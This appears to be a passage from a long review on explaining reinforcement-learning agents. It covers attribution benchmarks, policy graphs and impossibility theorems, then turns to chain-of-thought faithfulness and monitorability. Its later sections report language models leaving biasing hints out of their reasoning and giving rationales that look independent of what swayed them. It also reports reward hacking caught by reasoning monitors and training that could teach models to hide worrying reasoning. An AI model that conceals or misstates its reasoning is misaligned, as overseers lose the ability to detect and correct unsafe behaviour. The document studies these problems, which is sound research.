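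| Cart Pole test | Better score | TabularSHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action after zeroing top-ranked inputs | Lower | 0.134 | 0.260 |
| Same action after zeroing bottom-ranked inputs | Higher | 0.960 | 0.837 |
| Change in output after adding noise to top-ranked inputs | Higher | 0.452 | 0.654 |
| Change in output after adding noise to bottom-ranked inputs | Lower | 0.522 | 0.311 |

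TabularSHAP is clearly better by the first two rows. By the last two, its ranking is backwards, because noise in the inputs it ranked lowest changed the output more than noise in the inputs it ranked highest. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the noise tests, which they say lack a solid theoretical basis. The masking tests also have a problem, because setting an input to zero in Cart Pole doesn't remove information. An angle of zero means that the pole is upright, and a position of zero means that the cart is in the middle, so masking these inputs gives the policy the values of a safe state.

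In Flappy Bird, an uneven mix of actions can distort a test. The agent flaps about once for every ten times it does nothing, so a rule that never flaps would match it about 91 per cent of the time. For all six methods other than TabularSHAP, zeroing the supposedly important inputs changed the action less often than zeroing the unimportant ones.

Stability is measured by slightly altering an input in several ways and dividing the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input. The score is the largest of these ratios, so lower scores mean more stable explanations. DeepSHAP, one of the gradient-based methods, was the most stable overall, but the scores depended heavily on the game. In Cart Pole they ranged from about 14 for Integrated Gradients to about 55 for a method that blurs the input, so a 1 per cent change in the input could change the explanation by 14 to 55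 per cent, depending on the method. In an online basketball game with 520 inputs, all seven methods scored between 1 and 2.

High stability isn't always a good sign, because an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but gives no information about the policy's decisions. The hospital robot switches routes when the head count goes from three to four, so an accurate explanation of its action must also change abruptly at that point.

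Computing times also varied with the game. On Lunar Lander, which has eight inputs, every method took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation. On the basketball game, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds, while TabularLIME and GradientSHAP took about 10 seconds. The hospital robot would have made 20 decisions in that time.

The best evidence for TabularSHAP comes not from the benchmark but from a combat game made by NetEase, where Xiong and colleagues work. Computer-controlled players kept attacking twice before using a special skill, although experts use it after one attack. The attributions pointed to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a bug that stopped the game from recognizing that the player was still on the ground. After they fixed it, the computer-controlled players learned the expert move. Fixing the bug tested the attribution in the real game and confirmed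 it, though only for one decision that the company chose to report.

### A policy graph and its fidelity

In 2025, Shefin and colleagues tested xSRL, which produces a different kind of explanation, a graph of the whole policy. It starts from a method called CAPS, which records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups similar situations into clusters. CAPS picks a set of clusters that predicts the agent's movements well and is still readable. Each cluster becomes a node, with an English label made from phrases the user supplies, such as "near the wall". Arrows between nodes show the agent's actions and how likely each move is.

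xSRL adds two numbers to each node. One is the expected return from the task, and the other is the expected cost of breaking safety rules:

Q_risk(s, a) = E[Σ γ^k c_k]

Here c_k is the safety cost k steps ahead. A separate network learns this value from the finished policy's behavior, so the method doesn't need access to the policy's internals. The graph shows this value averaged over all the situations in each node. If a second policy takes over in dangerous situations, the arrows also show whether a move was a task decision or a safety decision.

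To measure fidelity, Shefin and colleagues ran each agent for about 2,000 steps in a simulated navigation task and averaged the results for five graphs. The agents had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The researchers attacked one agent by forcing it to take harmful actions, and they protected others with three methods from earlier work:

| Agent | Actions matched | Error in risk | Error in task return |
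|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Original, under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| Protected by AdvExRL | 34.25% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Protected by RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| Protected by SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

Even without an attack, the graph gave the wrong action more than a third of the time, and about two-thirds of the time for the protected agents. The paper's introduction gives the error in risk as below 33.5 per cent, but this is true of only one of the five agents. It is hard to say whether 63.4 per cent is good for a graph of this size, because the table doesn't include another method or a simple guess for comparison.

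The graph's accuracy may have dropped under attack because the attacker chooses some of the actions, so the graph has to describe a mixture of two policies. Shefin and colleagues attribute the drop to less consistent behaviour. An operator would rely on the graph most during an attack, when it is less accurate. The graph was much more accurate at identifying which policy controlled the RRL-MF agent, at 94.7 per cent, but the task policy made most of that agent's decisions, so always answering "task" would also have scored well.

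The researchers also used the graph to find the original agent's weak points, attacking it in situations that the graph marked as risky. At a 50 per cent attack rate, the agent's safety fell by about 72 per cent. This suggests that the risk values contain useful information. A comparison with attacks in randomly chosen situations would show how much of the damage was due to choosing situations with the graph.

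In one study, 270 participants watched videos of the agents, saw one of three explanations, and answered questions about what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. For the protected agents, they got 77.4 per cent right with xSRL, 73.7 per cent with a CAPS graph, and 68.9 per cent with only the two numbers. For unprotected agents under attack, xSRL and CAPS tied at 60.4 per cent, so adding the risk values did not help there. Participants therefore did best on the agents whose actions the graph matched worst. They may have got much of their information from the videos, or needed only the broad pattern to answer. In either case, their answers are not evidence that the graph is accurate.

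### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better experiments won't remove every limit on attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some widely used methods can't reliably answer the common question of how a small change in an input affects the output. The proof covers methods with two properties, including SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients. First, the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over a set of reference cases. This property is called completeness, but it has nothing to do with how much of a policy an explanation covers. Second, if each input contributes separately to the output, an input's score depends only on its own contribution.

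The hospital robot shows how this goes wrong. The value of going through the ward is 12 when the corridor is empty and falls by 1.5 for each person in it. Suppose half the reference cases have an empty corridor and half have four people in it, so the average value is 9. With one person there, the value is 10.5 and the head count gets a score of +1.5, although one more person would lower the value. With two people, the value is 9 and the score is 0, although each additional person would still lower the value by 1.5.

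Someone who knew that the value falls in a straight line could still work out the slope from the +1.5. But suppose a second network gives values of 10, 10.5 and 11 for zero, one and two people, and 8 for four. Its average over the reference cases is also 9, so with one person in the corridor the head count again gets +1.5, even though adding a second person raises the value in this network and lowers it in the first.

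The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour close to the current situation and any score, there is a network that has both, because its designer can adjust the outputs far away until the average comes out right. A user who sees only the score therefore can't tell two such behaviours apart. Bilodeau and colleagues state this in terms of a test's sensitivity, which is how often it detects an effect that exists, and its specificity, which is how often it correctly reports that there is none:

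specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. No test based only on these scores can guarantee more than a coin toss does for every network in a sufficiently flexible class.

The theorem is about guarantees, so attributions could still work well on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight data sets, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients and two other local methods did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The theorem applies equally to a network that outputs Q-values, but the experimental results may not, because the networks tested made predictions rather than choosing actions.

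The scores still correctly divide the difference between this output and the average, which is all they are defined to do. The gradient gives the right answer for very small changes, and most methods do for linear models. The simplest way around the theorem is to run the model with different values of the input and look at the results. For the robot, that means computing the value for each number of people from zero to four, which takes five runs and answers the question directly. The theorem also doesn't apply to surrogates, policy graphs or counterfactuals that someone has checked by rerunning the policy.

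A more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), argues that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. The argument assumes only the "Rashomon property", which is that equally good models can rely on different inputs. Suppose a hospital trains the robot's network twice, and one network relies on the head count and the other on the time of day. Faithful rankings would put a different input first for each network, so they wouldn't be stable. Using the same ranking for both would be wrong about one of them, unless the two inputs were tied, which would make the ranking incomplete.

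The core proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked the formal version. How much the result matters depends on the question. A hospital asking only about the network it has installed can accept a ranking that would change after retraining, but a regulator who approves a robot based on which inputs it uses would have to recheck them after each training run.

### Why there is no overall ranking of methods

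Results from different tests are hard to combine, which makes it hard to tell which method is the most accurate. If one method beats another at Pac-Man with black filler, and a third beats a fourth at Cart Pole with added noise, we still don't know how the first compares with the third. Milani and colleagues complained in 2022 that test settings ranged from toy control problems to games to real healthcare data, and asked for benchmarks with standard settings and measures. They wanted some benchmarks to compare methods of the same type and others to compare any kind of explanation for a given task, with people taking part in both. XRL-Bench is partly a benchmark of the first kind, but it covers only attributions and involves no human judges. Its developers also built the method that leads its masking tests, and the developers of xSRL likewise tested their own method.

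Even a much larger set of comparisons might not identify a single most accurate method. Changing the filler from black to noise put Occlusion Sensitivity below a random map, and changing it from zeros to noise reversed the result for TabularSHAP. A claim that one method is more accurate than another therefore has to specify the policy, the situations, the output and the kind of change. A team explaining a particular policy can learn more from a small test on that policy, using changes that could really occur, than from another team's results on Atari games.

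## Is an AI agent's written reasoning an accurate account of its decisions?

Many deployed agents are language models trained by reinforcement learning that work through a problem in text before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, looks like an explanation, and the model writes it without being asked for one. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes how such models now operate computers, work with people and with each other, and carry out research projects. When one of them deletes the wrong file, the obvious way to find out why is to read the chain of thought it wrote just before.

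An agent's written reasoning comes from the policy itself, unlike a saliency map or a surrogate. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next piece of text or a call to a tool. Each sentence of reasoning is therefore an action, and it becomes part of the state in which the model chooses the next one. The reasoning can influence the decision this way, but it may still be an inaccurate account of it.

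Suppose the hospital uses a language-model agent to decide which ward the robot serves first. The agent writes "Ward 3 has the most urgent request" and sends the robot to Ward 3. In fact it tends to favour whichever ward is at the top of its list, and today that is Ward 3. A pharmacist who reads the sentence might conclude that it caused the choice, that it mentions what influenced the choice, or only that it lets her predict the choice. Each of these claims needs its own test:

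- To test causation, an engineer changes the sentence to name Ward 5 and lets the agent continue. If the robot still goes to Ward 3, the sentence didn't cause the choice.
- To test whether the text mentions the influence, she moves Ward 5 to the top of the list and starts again. If the robot now goes to Ward 5 and the agent again writes only about urgency, the text has left out the list.
- To test prediction, she hides the decision and asks someone who has read only the reasoning where the robot will go.

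Written reasoning can cause and predict a decision without fully explaining it. The order of the list may lead the agent to write that Ward 3 is the most urgent, and the agent may then send the robot there because of that sentence. The sentence would predict the choice perfectly, but it would not tell the pharmacist that the order of the list had influenced it.

### Does the text cause the answer?

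In early tests, researchers altered a model's written reasoning to see whether this changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues also compared a model's answers with and without its reasoning, and called the reasoning post hoc if the answers matched. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, reasoning affected answers more as models grew to 13 billion parameters, and less in larger models.

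*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions this result, which came from a single family of models. The main concern is that if a model gets nearly every question right without reasoning, then reasoning can change few of its answers, so the model scores as unfaithful because it is good at the task.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) works sentence by sentence. It removes one sentence at a time and counts how often the answer changes (necessity), then shows the model each sentence alone and counts how often that is enough for the answer (sufficiency). It also shuffles the order. If the answer really depends on a chain of steps, necessity should be high and sufficiency low, so the summary score is

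necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

When a group of small models judged whether a text was positive or negative, necessity was 8 per cent and sufficiency was 76 per cent, for a score of 0.08 × 0.24 = 0.019. On school mathematics, necessity was 55 per cent and sufficiency was 14 per cent, for a score of 0.473. The same models can therefore depend on their reasoning for one task and hardly at all for another.

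The paper also tested 16 frontier models. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, had necessity below 18 per cent and scored at most 0.03, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning scored above 0.2. Writing more text was not enough by itself, since Grok-4 did worse on the sentiment task with reasoning switched on than off.

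"Decorative" is probably too strong for some of these cases. If the hospital's agent writes that Ward 3 is urgent and that the other wards can wait, deleting either sentence may leave the choice unchanged even though both contributed. Deleting a sentence also produces a text that the model would not have written, so this test has the same weakness as blacking out part of the robot's camera image.

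Another approach alters the model instead of the text. Researchers train the model to forget the knowledge behind one reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that compares such tests, finds that faithfulness measured through the text and faithfulness measured through the model's knowledge are related but asymmetric. It also warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve it on another.

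### Do models mention the hints they use?

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added biasing features to prompts and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of hard reasoning questions. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A), and the models then chose (A) more often on new questions. In another version, the user suggested an answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, the largest drop in the study. The written reasoning typically argued for the wrong option on its merits and did not mention the pattern or the suggestion. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models.

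Those older models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic repeated the idea with two models that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer in the question's metadata. In the cases where the hint switched the model to the hinted answer, Claude acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent.

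These rates apply only to answers that a hint changed. If hints changed 20 answers out of 100, a rate of 25 per cent would mean that the reasoning mentioned the hint for 5 of those 20 answers and left it out for the other 15. The test would not show whether the reasoning for the remaining 80 answers was accurate.

Reasoning models may still account for their decisions more accurately than ordinary models do. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. However, the comparison used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

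*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to take a second look at option C and find a good argument for it. If that argument then settles the answer, the text is a true account of part of what happened. In the terms used for other explanations, it is sound but incomplete. (It is different when the model writes that there is no hint and uses it anyway, and *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* cites cases of exactly that. Such a sentence is false.)

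This is a fair objection to calling every omission a lie. But the pharmacist wanted to know whether the list had affected the choice, and the written reasoning left that out, so it didn't give her the explanation she needed.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that models that reason in human language offer an opportunity for safety, because people can read the text for signs of an intention to misbehave. The argument works best for tasks a model can't do without writing. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than that allows, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division, so some of the working has to pass through the text.

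There is good evidence that an agent's written reasoning is useful in practice. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had an ordinary language model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of a more advanced agent during its training on coding tasks. GPT-4o was looking for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. It caught far more reward hacking than a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

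Korbak and colleagues call the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommend it only alongside other safety methods. One limit is that the agent only has to write out the steps the task requires. Planning a route through six wards may require written steps, but favouring the ward at the top of a list does not, so the agent could write out an accurate plan without mentioning the bias.

Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model can do many more tasks with its reasoning switched off than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited in the card, suggest that the length of task a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

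Changes in design could further reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each word. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read the reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

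### What happens when training rewards the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a grader (often another language model) scores each run. If the grader also scores the reasoning, the total reward becomes

R = R_task + λR_text

where λ is the weight given to the text. Suppose a delivery to Ward 3 earns 20, and the grader adds 2 for "Ward 3 has the most urgent request" but nothing for "Ward 3 was at the top of the list". The two runs earn 22 and 20 for the same delivery. Training will make the sentence about urgency more common, whether or not urgency had anything to do with the choice.

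The agent could also earn the extra 2 points honestly, by starting to choose wards by urgency. But the grader sees only the sentence, not the computation behind it, so it can reward only plausibility, and changing a sentence may be easier to learn than changing how the agent chooses. Similarly, when a grader marks down admissions of worrying behavior, the model can avoid the penalty either by stopping the behavior or by no longer writing about it.

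Developers have accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models, Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI later found that graders had seen the reasoning during part of the training of several of its models.

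Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's evidence that accidentally grading models' written reasoning during training did little harm. Letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning, nearly all of them with more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties it measured didn't change much. The reviewer, who mostly agreed with OpenAI, wrote that this removed 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

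The remaining concern is that a model might learn to leave out rare statements without any change in its average monitorability score. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that in 0.1 per cent of those runs the model had written about a harmful goal, and the grader had marked it down each time. The review gives the share of runs involved as 1.5 in 10,000, but the correct figure is 1.5 in 100,000, so the pressure in this example would be ten times weaker than the review's figure implies. Redwood would presumably reply that frontier training runs are enormous, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much pressure it takes to have an effect.

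Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove every source of pressure on it either. The review notes that rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that new models sometimes learn from text written by older ones, whose reasoning may already be less informative. It suggests that both effects could matter more than the accidents.

OpenAI's new guidelines nevertheless include a rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

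### Why GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later, its system card for Astra reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The claim that a model is monitorable is a version of the prediction claim, and it can be true even if the written reasoning isn't a full account of the decision.

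In these tests, Astra did a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as a monitor by answering a question about what Astra had done. Some questions asked whether a planted change, such as a hint, had influenced Astra's answer. Others asked which steps Astra had taken on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether its output had a certain property, such as containing a reward hack. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI did not encourage Astra to hide anything.

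The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of real cases and leaves 90 per cent of innocent ones unflagged scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores 0 because it leaves no innocent cases unflagged.

The monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it could see only the reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often left out or weakened the evidence, and more often wrote little or nothing. The gap was smaller for longer reasoning. This suggests that Astra's reasoning had mostly become less complete rather than false.

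In two tests, one using health queries called Patient Opinion and one about destructive actions, Astra's reasoning remained less revealing even at greater lengths. The planted change shifted its answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". However, Astra's final answers to the Patient Opinion queries acknowledged the planted change more often than its predecessor's did. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra overall, though one that saw everything still generally did worse.

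OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did no significant direct grading of the reasoning, so the rule about graders would probably not have prevented the decline. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for other causes. Models could do more without written reasoning if they were better at predicting text after their initial training or had certain designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make a model better at following instructions about how its reasoning should look. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

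OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal and says the results show the need for ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought. OpenAI released Astra anyway because, in the company's tests, it respected safety and security restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

It may be possible to train for informative reasoning without rewarding reasoning that looks good. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its own output. The quantity is called mutual information:

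I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A | C)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about the output A before anyone reads the reasoning C, and H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the robot is equally likely to go to either of two wards, H(A) is 1 bit. Reasoning that includes "Ward 3 is the most urgent" might remove all of that uncertainty, while "I have considered every request carefully" removes none. The method doesn't require a monitor or labels for good and bad reasoning.

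Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been altered this way. But the reward is for making the output predictable, and the hospital agent's sentence about urgency already does that, so an agent could receive the full one-bit reward every time without mentioning the list.

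## Who needs the explanation, and for what decision?

A nurse who reads "Ward 3 has the most urgent request" knows where the robot is going, which is all she needs if she only wants to be at the door when the medicine arrives. The same sentence is a poor explanation for a patient in Ward 5 who has waited 40 minutes for a painkiller. The patient has a different decision to make, and needs to know that the agent favours whichever ward is at the top of its list.

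### Five users and their decisions

| User | Decision | Question | Scope | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to repair | Why does it wait outside empty wards? | One action, then the whole policy | Feature attribution, Q-values |
| Operator | Whether to take over | Is it stuck, or waiting for something? | The next minute of this run | One sentence with a forecast |
| Affected person | Whether to object | Why did Ward 3 come before us? | One decision | Counterfactual |
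| Auditor | Whether to approve it | How does it behave in every ward? | The whole policy | Readable rules, or a tested surrogate |
| Investigator | What caused the accident | Which choice led to the collision? | A recorded sequence | Replay with counterfactuals |

Suppose the robot has started to wait outside empty wards at night. The developer can use a feature attribution to see which input pushes it towards waiting at one such moment. If it is the head count, the camera may be mistaking a reflection in the floor for a person, and covering the reflection will show whether this is the cause. She can also read the raw Q-values. For a fault in the whole policy, *BXRL* (2026) describes COUNTERPOL, which finds the smallest change to a policy that would bring its return to a chosen target. Her main risk is stopping at the first convincing cause, because putting a mat over the reflection won't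 fix the problem if the robot also waits outside carpeted wards.

A porter at the control desk sees the robot waiting outside a busy ward and must decide whether to drive it by hand. The message "Waiting because someone is about to leave; otherwise it would go round" gives him the information he needs. Saulières describes methods that give the probability that an action will lead to success, which would also suit him. But a message can correctly report the policy's reason even when that reason is mistaken. If the visitors by the door have stopped to talk, nobody is about to leave, and the message will lead the porter to leave the robot waiting.

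For the patient in Ward 5, a useful counterfactual is "If your ward had been at the top of the list, the robot would have come to you first." It gives her grounds to object, whatever her legal rights. "If the nurse had marked your request as urgent, the robot would have come to you first" may be equally true, but it could lead her to complain about the nurse. Whoever chooses which explanation she gets can therefore influence where she directs her complaint. A single decision also can't show her whether Ward 5 regularly comes last. She would need a record of many deliveries to see that.

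The auditor has to decide whether the robot may run without a porter. A robot that earns a reward of 8 per delivery in nine wards and −2 in the tenth still averages 7, so an average can hide the one ward where the robot does badly. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) recommends reporting each part of the reward separately, and reporting results for each group of users or robots. It also warns that violations of safety rules are likely to be very rare in a system's logs. A policy summary drawn from those logs may therefore contain no violations, and an auditor could take that as evidence that the robot never commits any.

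Suppose the robot knocks over a patient halfway along the ward corridor. The corridor is too narrow to turn in, so the investigator needs an explanation of the decision to enter it, made 20 seconds earlier, rather than of the last action before the impact. For that she needs the recorded images and the version of the policy that was running at the time. Perhaps the images show only three people because a fourth was behind a curtain. If she reruns the decision with all four people included and the robot goes round instead of entering, the fault lies in what the camera could see.

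### Why this and not that?

Most of these questions contain a comparison. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, drawing on a survey of more than 250 publications. His first major finding is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. He calls the alternative the foil. "Why did the robot go round?" has a different answer for each foil:

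| Why did it go round... | Answer |
|---|---|
| ...instead of through the ward? | It saves 5 points of disturbance and loses only 4 points of time |
| ...instead of waiting? | Nobody was likely enough to leave |
| ...when it went through an hour ago? | There were three people then and there are four now |
| ...when the other robot went through? | The other robot's designers set a higher penalty for time |

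All four answers are true, but each is useless to someone who asked a different question. The foil also determines what to leave out. The robot earns 20 points for the delivery on either route, so the delivery doesn't explain why it chose one over the other, though it would explain why the robot set off at all. Miller's second finding is that people rarely expect to hear every cause and accept one or two, which the comparison with the foil helps to select.

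Miller also concludes that probabilities are less effective in explanations than causes. This is true for the patient, who would learn little from hearing that the robot serves Ward 3 first on 60 per cent of days. It doesn't apply to the auditor, who needs to know how often things go wrong. Miller was writing mainly about everyday explanations of particular events.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes finding a contrastive answer by supposing that the alternative had happened and looking for what would have gone wrong. If a vehicle took road A, and any other road would have taken longer, the answer is that it took road A to save time. For a learned policy, this is only a hypothesis, because a vehicle that had learned to follow the car in front might have taken the same road. To test it, someone has to change the journey times and see whether the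 vehicle's choice changes.

People seldom state the foil, the alternative they have in mind for comparison, so whoever answers has to guess it. Asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton replied, "because that's where the money is", which explains why he chose banks over other places but not why he robbed at all. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how listeners make this guess by giving 200 people 15 short stories. One group chose the foil they thought the person asking had in mind. The other three groups judged, respectively, what could happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, and what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what could happen next. The three kinds of judgement overlapped a good deal, so the study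 can't fully separate them.

A program that generated explanations by always comparing the robot's action with the next-best one would explain why the robot didn't wait, since waiting has a Q-value of 6.9 and going through the ward has 6. That wouldn't help a nurse who expected the robot to come through the ward and wanted to know why it didn't. Language models may not reliably guess which alternative a person has in mind either. In the same study, GPT-5.2 picked the most common human answer for 10 of the 15 stories and Llama-3.1-70B for 12, while two smaller models picked it for 5 and 6.

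One way to handle this problem is to answer every reasonable version of the question. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) takes this approach for agents that programmers build from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the answer combines the explanations for all the alternatives available to the agent. For the robot, that would mean mentioning both the disturbance and the low chance of anyone leaving. The answer gets longer as the number of alternatives grows, so the approach suits a robot with three actions better than one with thirty.

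Another way is to ask users what they expected. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues let users draw the route they expected. If that route is impossible, the program finds a similar one that is possible and prompts the user to confirm that they meant it. The program calculates routes and doesn't learn a policy, but the kinds of explanation the paper lists apply to both. The expected route may score worse than the planned one, break a constraint, or be impossible because of the robot's build or surroundings. The program may also have stopped searching too early. In one simulation, it would have found the expected route around a table with 30 seconds of computing instead of 10.

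The right kind of explanation depends on what the person asking can change. A building manager can use "the corridor is too narrow to turn in," while the robot's mechanical designer can use "the robot's base is too long to turn," although both describe the same obstacle. Brandão and colleagues showed their explanations to 29 experienced roboticists, whose median satisfaction was 6 out of 7. This rating doesn't show that the explanations would have helped them do their jobs better.

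### What the owner of a system needs to know

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list explainability among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators. They argue that the people who own and run real systems need reassurance about what a controller's actions are meant to achieve, especially when its approach is unexpected. After an error, owners also need to find its cause.

A controller's longer-term intent may not be visible in any single action. Suppose the robot stops by the lifts for ten seconds just before noon. Its 20 decisions to wait lose it 2 points in total, and each looks like a fault. But if lunch then empties the ward corridor, going through it earns 12, so the plan earns 10 overall, compared with 7 for going round at once. An owner who sees only the waiting might switch the robot off.

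The paper suggests that evidence about intent could come from a policy written as a readable program, or from the possible futures that some agents simulate before they act. Those futures would show the corridor emptying at noon. The paper proposes testing explanations by how well people understand the intent, but reports no such test, so its account of owners' needs is an argument from practice.

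Explanations can also show owners that they asked for the wrong thing. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that owners are often unclear about what they want to optimize, and discover further requirements only after training an agent on one measure. A hospital that is told "It went through the ward to save 20 seconds" may realize that saving 20 seconds doesn't matter to it.

### Explaining a decision by similar cases

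Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed an explanation for a particular purpose. They wanted people in fields such as medicine to be able to trace each decision to "a supportive basis", meaning earlier cases and how they turned out. Their method, the Accountable Offline Controller, uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past decisions without trying out new ones. It chooses an action as follows:

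1. It draws a number of possible actions at random, usually 100.
2. For each action, a neural network condenses the current situation, the recent history and the action into a short list of numbers, b.
3. The method looks for a small group of recorded cases whose own lists surround b, and weights them so that their average comes as close to b as possible.
4. It discards the actions with the poorest matches and takes the one with the best weighted average outcome among the rest.

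In symbols, the match and the estimated outcome use the same weights w_c, which are never negative and add up to 1:

b ≈ Σ w_c b_c  and  v = Σ w_c v_c

Here b_c is the list for recorded case c, and v_c is that case's outcome, such as the return. Sharing the weights makes sense because the designers train the network to make the outcome a linear function of the list.

Suppose b contains only the number of people in the ward, and the record has no run through the ward with exactly four people. The nearest cases are a run with three people, one of whom stepped aside, and a run with five, two of whom did. Their returns were 7 and 2. Four is halfway between three and five, so each case gets a weight of 0.5, and going through has an estimated value of 4.5. If the matching runs for the long way round met nobody and earned 8 each, the robot goes round.

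These cases determine the choice, so the explanation isn't post hoc. A user can check several things:

- Whether the cases are really comparable. A nurse might know that the three people in the first run were all asleep.
- How much the outcomes vary. The true value of going through is 6, and the estimate of 4.5 reflects the luck of two runs. Sun and colleagues advise caution when outcomes differ widely between similar cases.
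- Whether similar cases received different treatments, which suggests a borderline decision.
- The residual, which is the distance between b and the closest average that the cases can produce. A large residual means that the record contains nothing quite like the present situation.

The residual also affects performance. On a simulated pendulum that sometimes responded to its controls in reverse, the method scored about −1 when it kept the half of the candidate actions with the smallest residuals, and −853 when it kept them all. It also scored about −1 with 20 nearby cases to draw on, but −510 with 10, so shortening the list of cases to make it easier to read could make the policy perform much worse.

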